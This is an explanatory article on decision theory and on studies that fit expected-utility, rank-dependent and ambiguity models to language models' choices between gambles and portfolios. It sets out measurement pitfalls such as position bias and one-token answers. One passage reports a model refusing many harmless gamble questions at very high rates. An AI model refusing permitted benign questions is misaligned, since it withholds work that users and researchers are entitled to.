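# Do language models behave like rank-dependent or ambiguity-averse decision makers?

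## Expected utility and its rivals, and what each predicts

Decision theory studies choices between options with uncertain results, such as whether to insure a house or back a new drug. Economists and psychologists have proposed several formulas for these choices and tested them by offering people gambles. The standard one is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave its modern form in the 1940s. People depart from it in regular ways, and two families of rival theories were developed in response. Rank-dependent theories, which include the current version of prospect theory, describe decision makers who overweight some probabilities and underweight others. Theories of ambiguity aversion describe decision makers who avoid a bet because they do not know its odds.

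Researchers have since given large language models the same gambles and fitted the same formulas to their answers. The results matter most when a model acts on someone's behalf, such as by buying or investing, because it is risking that person's money.

In this work, a model "behaves like" a rank-dependent chooser if its choices fit the rank-dependent formula better than they fit the alternatives, whether or not it calculates anything like that formula. Economists make the same reservation about people. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage* that someone whose preferences obey the axioms of expected utility acts as if maximising it, and need not be aware of having any utilities or probabilities.

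### Expected value, expected utility and independence

Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of paying $100, a 60% chance of paying $20 and a 30% chance of paying nothing. Its expected value is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, or 0.1 × $100 + 0.6 × $20 + 0.3 × $0 = $22. A decision maker who cared only about expected value would trade the gamble for any sure sum above $22 and refuse any sum below $22.

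Expected utility theory leaves room for the second $50 to matter less than the first. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), and the chooser ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose utility is the square root of the dollar amount. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.47 = 3.68 units of utility, so the chooser finds it exactly as good as a sure payment of about $13.57. This sure amount is called the certainty equivalent, and the $8.43 gap between it and the expected value is called the risk premium (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016, *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*). A risk-averse chooser prefers the expected value for certain to the gamble.

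Under expected utility, risk aversion is equivalent to having a concave utility function (one that flattens as the money grows). De Giorgi and Mahmoud stress that this equivalence does not hold in other theories, where caution may come from how a chooser treats probabilities rather than money. A low certainty equivalent alone is therefore consistent with several of the theories below.

The independence axiom separates expected utility from its rivals. As Kashaev and Aguiar (2021) state it in *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility*, a person weakly prefers gamble p to gamble q if and only if they weakly prefer αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r, for any third gamble r and any proportion α above zero. For example, if you choose p or q before a coin toss, then play your choice on heads and r on tails, r should not affect your choice, because you play it on tails whichever you chose.

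Under expected utility, a chooser who prefers lottery p to lottery q must still prefer p when each is mixed with a third lottery r in the same proportions, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If p and q each get weight α > 0, the mixtures have expected utilities α·EU(p) + (1 − α)·EU(r) and α·EU(q) + (1 − α)·EU(r), and the r terms cancel in the comparison. This holds for every utility function u, so none can account for a preference that reverses under mixing. The best-known reversals are those that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

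### When nobody states the odds

Most decisions come without printed probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases by letting the chooser's own degrees of belief stand in for the missing numbers. In subjective expected utility an option f pays xᵢ if event Eᵢ happens, and its worth is

W(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ)

where P is the chooser's personal probability. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates has exactly one such P, along with a utility function, that fits all their choices. Beliefs thus become something an observer can read off from bets. Somebody who would rather stake a prize on horse A than on horse B thinks A likelier to win.

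The most important postulate is the sure-thing principle, which Pawitan and Lee illustrate with a race between three horses. If you prefer a bet that pays $100 if A wins to one that pays $100 if B wins, you should still prefer the first bet when both also pay $100 if C wins, because the addition is the same for both. Pawitan and Lee note that the principle is equivalent to the independence axiom when the probabilities are known.

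### Weighting probabilities by rank

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain choices that expected utility cannot. The theory included a probability weighting function, w(p), which turns a stated probability into the weight it carries in choice. The first version weighted each outcome separately, so a gamble's value was the sum of w(pᵢ)u(xᵢ).

That simple recipe has a flaw. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the curve for gains as

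w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

With γ = 1, the curve is a straight line and w(p) = p. With γ = 0.61, it rises steeply near zero, flattens in the middle and steepens again near certainty. A 10% chance then gets a weight of about 0.186 and a 5% chance about 0.132, so two separate 5% chances have a combined weight of 0.263, well above that of a single 10% chance.

A 10% chance of $100 is better than a gamble that offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, because the second gamble pays the same or a dollar less whatever happens. But if each probability is weighted separately and utility is linear, the first is worth $18.63 and the second $26.19, so the formula values the worse gamble more highly. Economists call this a violation of first-order stochastic dominance. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, show that the problem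 is general. When the weighting curve is steep near zero, splitting one prize into two nearly equal ones inflates its total weight. Kahneman and Tversky had addressed the problem in 1979 by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options before they evaluate anything, but most economists found this assumption ad hoc.

The Australian economist John Quiggin supplied a better repair in 1982. In rank-dependent utility the curve applies to cumulative probabilities. Order the outcomes from best to worst. The weight of each one is

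w(probability of that outcome or better) − w(probability of something strictly better)

and the gamble is worth the sum of these weights times the utilities. For the three-outcome gamble introduced above, with the Tversky–Kahneman curve and linear utility, the calculation runs as follows.

| Outcome | Probability | That outcome or better | Strictly better | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.10 | w(0.10) = 0.186 | w(0) = 0 | 0.186 |
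| $20 | 0.60 | w(0.70) = 0.534 | w(0.10) = 0.186 | 0.348 |
| $0 | 0.30 | w(1) = 1 | w(0.70) = 0.534 | 0.466 |

The gamble is worth about 0.186 × 100 + 0.348 × 20 = $25.58, against an expected value of $22. The weights add to exactly 1 because each subtraction cancels part of the line before it. The same cancellation removes the dominance problem. Splitting the $100 prize into $100 and $99 now leaves the combined weight at 0.186, and the inferior gamble is worth $18.58, a few cents less than the better one.

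Here the weighting curve makes the chooser look risk-seeking only because utility is linear. With the earlier square-root utility, the certainty equivalent falls to about $11.68, below the $13.57 of an expected-utility chooser with the same utility function, because the extra weight on the worst outcome now lowers the gamble's value more than the extra weight on the best outcome raises it. A researcher who assumes the wrong utility function will therefore estimate the wrong weighting curve, and vice versa.

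Whether a small probability is overweighted also depends on the rank of its outcome. On this curve, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186 if it belongs to the best outcome and 0.288 if it belongs to the worst. It gets only 0.051 if it belongs to a middling outcome, with a 45% chance of something better and a 45% chance of something worse. Bernheim and Sprenger cite an earlier review of the field that gave the same warning and suggested that many users of the theory may have missed the point.

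Kashaev and Aguiar add up probabilities from the worst outcome rather than from the best. Their curve φ describes the same behaviour as w when φ(p) = 1 − w(1 − p), so a curve above the diagonal under one convention lies below it under the other. Expected utility is the special case w(p) = p, which also gives φ(p) = p.

Rank-dependent weighting is less well established as a description of how people choose than its popularity suggests. Most estimates of the weighting curve come from gambles with two outcomes. If a gamble pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the utility of nothing is zero, separate weighting and rank-dependent weighting both value it at w(p)u(x). Researchers can use such gambles to estimate the curve, but not to test whether people weight by rank.

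Bernheim and Sprenger ran a sharper test with three payoffs, X, Y and Z. They raised Y slightly and found how far Z had to fall before the subject was indifferent again. That trade-off measures the weight on Y relative to Z. Then they moved X from above Y to below it. Expected utility and separate weighting predict that the trade-off stays the same, while rank dependence predicts an abrupt change when X passes Y. In the worked example, the weight on the $20 would rise from 0.348 to 0.474 if the $100 prize shrank to $10. Curves fitted to the same subjects' simpler choices implied changes of 20% to 40%, but the observed changes were between −3% and +3%.

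The older theory, which weights each probability separately, also predicted wrongly. It implies that people will value a gamble more when one prize is split into two nearly equal ones, but Bernheim and Sprenger's subjects valued it less. They suggest that people dislike complicated gambles. A language model that doesn't weight outcomes by rank might therefore be no less humanlike.

### Cumulative prospect theory

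Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory joins rank-dependent weights to two further ideas, a reference point and loss aversion. Outcomes count as gains or losses from the reference point and not as levels of wealth. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

When the exponents are below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The factor λ measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and λ = 1 means no loss aversion. The theory still assigns weights to gains from the best outcome down, but it assigns weights to losses from the worst outcome up, using a separate curve. The gamble's value is the sum of the weighted gains and losses.

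Later studies quote parameter values estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. On each trial, a computer showed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The certainty equivalent was taken from the point where the student switched between the two. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Tversky and Kahneman considered the curve reliable only for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. They wrote that nearer the ends, people may greatly overweight a tiny chance or ignore it altogether.

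These numbers imply that the median chooser refuses an even bet to win $150 or lose $100, although its expected value is $25. The gain adds 0.421 × 82.2 = 34.6 to the bet's value, and the loss subtracts 0.454 × 2.25 × 57.5 = 58.8. When the students were asked what prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, their median answer was $202.

The theory's distinctive prediction is the fourfold pattern, as Tversky and Kahneman call it. In gambles that involve only gains or only losses, people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. A person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance shows two of the four parts. In the 1992 data, 22 of the 25 students showed all four. A curved utility function over total wealth has trouble producing this pattern, because it would have to make people seek risk at one probability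 and avoid it at another for the same small change in wealth.

In prospect theory, the chooser has to settle what counts as a gain or a loss before any weighting happens, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of this framing stage existed. In an experiment, the wording of the question usually sets the reference point. This makes the theory flexible, and it means that a test of loss aversion also tests whether the subject adopted the reference point the experimenter intended.

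### Ellsberg's urns

All the gambles so far had stated odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked how people choose when the odds are not given, and nearly every later test is modeled on his two thought experiments.

The first problem has two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in a proportion you aren't told. You win $100 if a ball drawn at random from your chosen urn is the colour you bet on. Ellsberg asked people which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. Most had no preference between the colours but chose the 50-50 urn both times.

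No probability fits that pair of answers. Let p be your degree of belief that a ball from the unknown urn is red. If you prefer the known urn when betting on red, then p < ½. If you also prefer it when betting on black, then 1 − p < ½, so p > ½, which contradicts the first inequality. The size of the prize and the shape of the utility function don't affect this result, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

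Preferring the known urn for one bet is consistent with expected utility. Someone who suspects that the unknown urn is mostly black should prefer the known urn when betting on red and the unknown urn when betting on black. Choosing the known urn for both bets is evidence against expected utility only if the preferences are strict, because a chooser with p = ½ is indifferent on both questions and may break both ties in favour of the known urn.

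In *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019), 158 of 200 human participants chose the urn with known odds both times, 26 chose the urn with unknown odds both times, and 16 switched. Many of the 158 may have disliked the unknown odds, but the questionnaire had no option for indifference, so it cannot distinguish them from participants who were indifferent and leaned one way. Asking for a small payment to play the known urn would help separate the two groups.

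Ellsberg fixed the winning colour in each question to prevent another problem. If the chooser could pick the colour as well as the urn, they could flip a coin to decide between red and black. This would give them an exact 50% chance of winning with the unknown urn, whatever it contains, so they would have no reason to avoid it.

The second problem uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black and yellow in an unknown mixture.

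| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose I over II and IV over III. Bets I and IV have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds, while the chances for II and III are unknown. Let b be the believed probability of black. Choosing I over II implies that ⅓ > b. Choosing IV over III implies that b plus the probability of yellow is greater than ⅓ plus the probability of yellow, so b > ⅓. No value of b satisfies both inequalities, which is the same problem as in the horse race. The two pairs of bets differ only in that yellow pays $100 in the second pair and nothing in the first, and by the sure-thing principle that should not matter.

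Ellsberg also met people with the opposite preferences, who chose II over I and III over IV. They seek ambiguity, and their choices also violate subjective expected utility. A study that only counts violations therefore cannot distinguish ambiguity aversion from ambiguity seeking.

Several of Ellsberg's subjects were leading theorists. Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, but Savage violated them even though he wrote them. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether people who violate the axioms are making a mistake. Ellsberg thought they were not. He said they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

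### Formulas for ambiguity aversion

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned that idea into an axiomatic theory in 1989. In maxmin expected utility the chooser holds a set C of probability distributions in place of a single one, works out the expected utility of a bet under each, and ranks bets by the lowest figure:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s)u(f(s))

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the colour of the ball. Suppose the utility of $100 is 1, the utility of nothing is 0, and C contains every mixture the three-colour urn allows. Bet I is then worth ⅓, and bet II is worth 0 because there may be no black balls. Bet III is worth ⅓ because there may be no yellow balls, and bet IV is worth ⅔. The model therefore predicts the usual choices of I over II and IV over III.

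The smooth model is less drastic. The chooser attaches a weight μ(P) to each candidate distribution, saying how plausible it is, and passes each expected utility through a second function φ before averaging:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(Σ P(s)u(f(s)))

If φ is a straight line, the candidate distributions average into one and the model reduces to subjective expected utility. A concave φ means the chooser dislikes a spread in the possible expected utilities, which is ambiguity aversion.

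Suppose the unknown urn holds either 25 or 75 red balls, with equal plausibility, and φ is the square root. A bet on red is then worth the average of √0.25 and √0.75, or 0.683, which is equivalent to a known chance of 46.7%. A bet on black has the same value. The smooth chooser would therefore prefer the known urn for either colour but would give up little to get it. A maxmin chooser with the same two candidates treats each bet on the unknown urn as a 25% chance. We cannot distinguish the models by the size of the premium alone, because nobody observes C, and a maxmin chooser with a narrower set would have the same premium as the smooth one.

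A third model, Choquet expected utility, replaces the weight w(probability) in rank-dependent utility with a "capacity", a measure of events whose values need not add up. For example, red and black might each have a capacity of 0.4, although together they have a capacity of 1.

Rank dependence and ambiguity aversion are separate traits. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2026) notes that the standard ambiguity models reduce to expected utility when the odds are known, so they cannot explain Allais's choices. Nor does rank dependence alone produce ambiguity aversion. A rank-dependent chooser who believes the unknown urn is half red gives a bet on either urn the weight w(½) and is indifferent between them. Laeven and Stadje's theory allows both traits. Its chooser judges each option by its lowest rank-dependent value across many candidate distributions,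 after a penalty that makes implausible distributions count less. Experiments that use only lotteries with stated odds therefore cannot reveal ambiguity aversion, and a strict preference for the known urn on both colours is not evidence of a curved w.

### What would count as evidence

| Theory | Pattern of choices that would support it |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Switches from gamble to sure amount at the average payoff, for small and large stakes and for gains and losses alike |
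| Expected utility | Certainty equivalents may differ from expected value, but no preference reverses when both gambles are mixed with the same third one |
| Subjective expected utility | One set of beliefs fits every bet: a chooser who strictly prefers the known urn for red strictly prefers the unknown urn for black |
| Rank-dependent utility | Reversals under mixing that a single curve w can fit, trade-offs between two payoffs that shift when a third passes one of them in rank, and no choice of a dominated gamble |
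| Cumulative prospect theory | The fourfold pattern, refusal of even bets unless the gain well exceeds the loss, and different choices when the same final amounts appear as gains or as losses |
| Maxmin, smooth (concave φ) and Choquet models of ambiguity aversion | A strict preference for the known urn on both colours, firm enough to survive a small price |

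## How a preference is inferred from a model's answers

The simplest method is to give a model one choice between two options. The prompt describes a gamble and a sure amount, labeled A and B, and the model answers with a letter. If it chooses a sure 8 tokens (points in an invented game) over a 50% chance of 20, it seems to value the gamble at 8 tokens or less. A single answer cannot narrow the value further, and it may be due to chance.

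A price list repeats the question with a range of sure amounts to find where the chooser switches between the gamble and the sure amount. Tversky and Kahneman used this method with their students. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice between this gamble and each of eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens. Their standard procedure is to present each pair separately, so that the model cannot see the rest of the list, and in both orders.

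They also asked about each amount 50 times, which makes 550 answers for one certainty equivalent. Repetition matters because a language model draws its reply from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always gives its likeliest reply, so a model that leans 51 to 49 towards the gamble looks as decided as one that leans 99 to 1. Mikaelson and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 and counted how often the model took each sure amount. They then fitted a curve to the counts:

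Pr(sure amount x chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x)))

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, or −b₀/b₁. Suppose a model is offered each amount 50 times and takes 6 tokens 5 times, 7 tokens 25 times and 8 tokens 45 times. Its certainty equivalent is 7 tokens, three below the gamble's expected value of 10. The steeper the curve, the narrower the range of amounts over which the model's answers are mixed.

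The list's step size limits the precision of the inferred preference. A model that maximizes expected value chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and is indifferent at 10. If it always breaks that tie in favour of the sure amount, the curve crosses at 9.5, so Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.5 as risk-neutral.

### Logits as utilities

Economists use random-utility models to describe choices that vary from one occasion to the next. In these models, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Researchers observe neither part in human subjects. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the rule by which a language model picks its next piece of text is exactly a random-utility model, and that the fixed part can be inspected.

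A language model writes in small units, usually words or parts of words. These are also called tokens, and "text token" will mean this kind here. For every text token i in its vocabulary, the model computes a score uᵢ, called a logit. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Now give each text token a random utility Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ. The shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The proof that the highest Uᵢ wins with exactly the softmax probability is short:

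1. Hold εᵢ fixed. Text token i beats a rival j if εⱼ is below (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ, and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that.
2. Multiply these probabilities over all rivals, then average over the possible values of εᵢ.
3. Substitute t = exp(−εᵢ). The average becomes the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).
4. Written out, 1/K is the softmax formula.

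If the logit for "A" is one unit above the logit for "B" and these are the only possible answers, the model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. Temperature changes how noisy the answers are, but not which answer is more likely. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, a researcher can read the strength of a preference from a single run. With a closed model, the researcher has to estimate it from repeated answers, as with people.

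The equivalence holds for any set of logits, even meaningless ones, so it alone is not evidence that a model has preferences. Each logit belongs to an answer letter, such as A, in one particular prompt. It can represent the utility of the option labeled with that letter only if it stays with that option when the letter or the other options change. Buchanan and Foster tested whether it does.

### Six coherence checks

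The study tested twelve models available in June 2026, seven open-weight and five closed. None was a reasoning model, and five dated from 2024. Each question asked the model to choose between two investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average. The model had to reply with a single letter.

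Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios between the labels, to separate the effect of the portfolios from the effect of their position. Suppose the position adds 1.4 to the logit of A, and the model prefers the portfolio first listed there by 0.6. The logit of A then exceeds the logit of B by 2.0 in the original order and by 0.8 after the swap. Half the difference between these two gaps is 0.6, the part due to the portfolios. They used this correction, or a three-option version of it, for the last four checks in the table.

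| Check | What a coherent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the offered letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between A and B when both label the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers a to c if it prefers a to b and b to c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
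| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse to better than another | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The last check concerns additions to a menu. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles. A score of 0.122, the average for Google's Gemma 4, means that adding an option nobody should want changes the odds by a factor of about 15.

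The perfect monotonicity scores are weaker evidence than they look. A portfolio with a higher average and a smaller spread can still do worse in some cases, so the check does not test for first-order dominance, which separate probability weighting violates. Buchanan and Foster note that a risk-seeking expected-utility maximiser might reasonably prefer the riskier portfolio, so the check also assumes some dislike of risk.

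In a follow-up test of the seven open-weight models, they counted how often a model chose the same position after the two portfolios were swapped, which means that position settled the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. They regard the failures of reflexivity as harmless, because a chooser who always takes the first of two identical portfolios loses nothing. That is hard to accept in general, because position matters most in close choices, which researchers need to measure a risk attitude precisely.

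To measure that attitude, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. The differences could affect an investor. Take a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. The estimate for GPT-4o mini, 0.004, implies the riskier portfolio, while the estimate for GPT-4o, 0.007, implies the safer one. The method also recovered known values of β when Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have them.

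However, some estimates depend heavily on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster laid out the same portfolios in a compact list, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to almost zero. Risk aversion over portfolios also does not always carry over to other gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, which valued the 50% chance of 20 tokens at 9.5, a risk-neutral answer. The two tasks describe risk differently, one by a standard deviation and the other by a probability. The evidence for "universal risk aversion" therefore covers only portfolio questions that a model answers with one letter.

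### Why one gamble cannot identify a theory

Suppose a model values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7 tokens. An expected-utility chooser with the utility function u(x) = x^0.66 would do the same, because 7^0.66 is half of 20^0.66. So would a chooser with linear utility and a probability weighting function that gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.35, since 0.35 × 20 = 7.

Other gambles can separate the two explanations. In the table, a 10% chance is assumed to have a weight of 0.186, as it does on Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve.

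| Gamble | Value with curved utility | Value with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 50% chance of 20, otherwise 10 | 14.7 | 13.5 |

A model that values the 10% chance at 3.7 tokens is risk-seeking there, since the expected value is 2, and no chooser with the curved utility function would pay so much. A value of 0.6 tokens would not show whether the model has curved utility or weights probabilities, because the weighting function w(p) = p^1.51 with linear utility gives the same values as the curved utility function for every gamble with one prize and otherwise nothing. The third gamble distinguishes the two because it pays something in either case. The weighting chooser values it at 10 tokens plus 35% of the further 10, or 13.5 tokens. The curved-utility chooser is less cautious here and values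 it more highly, because the worst outcome is no longer zero.

Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, which they acknowledge cannot capture non-linear probability weighting. They also say they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on additional tokens or dollars. The portfolio task gives an average and a spread but no probabilities, so a weighting function cannot be applied to it.

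### Consistent choices without expected utility

Another approach tests whether any stable preference could explain many choices, usually with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they like the first at least as much, and strictly more if the other would have cost less. GARP rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one is strict.

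For example, a shopper has 100 points to spend on two assets. When A costs 1 point per unit and B costs 2, the shopper buys 20 of A and 40 of B. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys 40 of A and 20 of B. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 points, so the choices imply that each bundle is strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The size of a violation is the fraction by which the budgets would have to shrink to remove it, which is a fifth here. The shopper therefore scores 0.8 on an index where 1 means perfectly consistent.

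Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this kind of task to 347 people and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Each run consisted of 25 budgets with random prices. In the risk version, one of the two assets paid out, each with probability one half. The model's consistency score averaged 0.998 over 100 runs, compared with 0.980 for people. The test could detect random behaviour, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

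The result comes from an old model and was sensitive to how the task was presented. The model's average score fell to 0.901 when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and to 0.843 when they offered eleven bundles from the same budget instead of a free choice. People's scores also fell, but by less.

A perfect score would still not show that the model maximised expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) states, for a similar portfolio task, the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that choices obey GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function over bundles fits them. Expected utility is only one such function. For example, a chooser who always buys equal amounts of both assets, and so gets the same payoff whichever one pays, never violates GARP. But when the prices differ, an expected-utility chooser with a smooth utility function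 would buy at least slightly more of the cheaper asset.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula αu(x₁) + (1 − α)u(x₂), where x₁ is the larger of two equally likely payoffs. Expected utility requires α = 0.5. Any other value makes a payoff's weight depend on its rank, and α is then w(0.5). The estimate was 0.618 for people, despite their high consistency scores, and 0.508 for GPT-3.5. The evidence that GPT-3.5 resembled an expected-utility chooser therefore comes from this estimate and not from GARP. Chen and colleagues did not estimate α for the reworded tasks because the model's choices there were too inconsistent.

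Economists have separate tests for the narrower theories. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) reviews those for expected utility, subjective expected utility and maxmin expected utility. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) applied tests of general utility maximisation, subjective expected utility and maxmin to the same people's choices, and most people failed the tests in their exact form.

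### Artefacts that can pass for preferences

A model that always picks the first option seems, in any single prompt, to have a strong preference. Averaging its answers over both orders makes it seem indifferent, because it then chooses each option half the time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model split almost evenly on eight questions of taste, which could mean either that it was indifferent or that it always picked the same position. A price list makes it easier to detect a model that always picks the same position, because the share of choices for the sure option stays at 50% in every row and the fitted curve never properly crosses 50%.

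How often the order of the options determines a model's choice depends on the model and the task. When models chose between two texts in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items across 27 runs, with a median of 40%. But in *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, 12 of the 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time.

Refusals are harder to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues found very high refusal rates in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and describe the model as extremely risk-averse. A model that refuses turns down both the sure tokens and the gamble, so its certainty equivalent is unknown, though refusing may well be cautious. Dropping refusals limits the estimate to the questions the model answered. Chen and colleagues dropped invalid replies, which made up 4.7% of the total at temperature 0.5 and 9.8% at temperature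 1.

One remedy is to give the model more answers to choose from. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models reply "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas and reported the rate of such replies separately. Allowing such replies in a test like Ellsberg's would help distinguish indifference from a weak preference. But the order of the options can affect these answers too. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items when only the order changed.

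Forcing a model to answer in one token creates further problems. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters, and comparing A with B ignores that quarter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, for an earlier generation of models, first-token probabilities poorly predicted the answer the model went on to write, especially on sensitive questions where it was likely to refuse.

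A one-letter answer also leaves the model no room to work through the problem. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe earlier experiments in which models chose gambles by expected value almost perfectly when they reasoned in writing, but chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities when they did not. If a model maximises expected value but miscalculates half of 20 as 7, its certainty equivalent for an even chance of 20 will be 7, and it will look risk-averse. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, warn that researchers who assume a model maximises perfectly will attribute its reasoning errors to its preferences.

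Written reasoning does not always help. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning before answering, all four remained risk-averse, but β fell in two and rose in two. The estimated effect of position grew in all four and reversed direction in Qwen3 8B.

Finally, the question may have been in the model's training data. The gambles of Allais and Ellsberg appear in many textbooks, along with the answers that most people give and those that the axioms require, and a model could reproduce either without evaluating the gambles. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in print. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that most of the six models it tested became less accurate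 as the wording of exam questions moved away from the published text. These results don't concern gambles, but they give experimenters a reason to change the amounts and the story while keeping the structure of the problem. If a famous violation then disappears, the model was more likely recalling an answer than expressing a preference.

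## Tests of the independence axiom

Allais devised two problems in which people's usual answers violate independence. The simpler one is best known from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version. People first choose between 3,000 for sure (A) and an 80% chance of 4,000 (B), then between a 25% chance of 3,000 (C) and a 20% chance of 4,000 (D). Most choose A and D. In the 1979 experiment, 80% chose A and 65% chose D, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

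Economists call this the common-ratio problem, because the second choice divides both chances of winning by four. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) writes C as a 25% chance of getting A and a 75% chance of nothing, and D as the same mixture with B in place of A. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. The algebra is short if the utility of nothing is zero:

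1. Choosing A over B implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000).
2. Choosing D over C implies 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000).
3. Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

A probability weighting function removes the contradiction. The two choices now imply u(3,000) > w(0.8)u(4,000) and w(0.2)u(4,000) > w(0.25)u(3,000), or together

w(0.8) < u(3,000)/u(4,000) < w(0.2)/w(0.25)

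Under expected utility, both ends of this range equal 0.8, so no utility function fits. Under Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting curve, the range runs from 0.607 to 0.897, which includes the ratio of 0.75 implied by linear utility.

| Option | Expected value | Value with weighted probabilities and linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,430 |
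| C: 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 872 |
| D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 1,043 |

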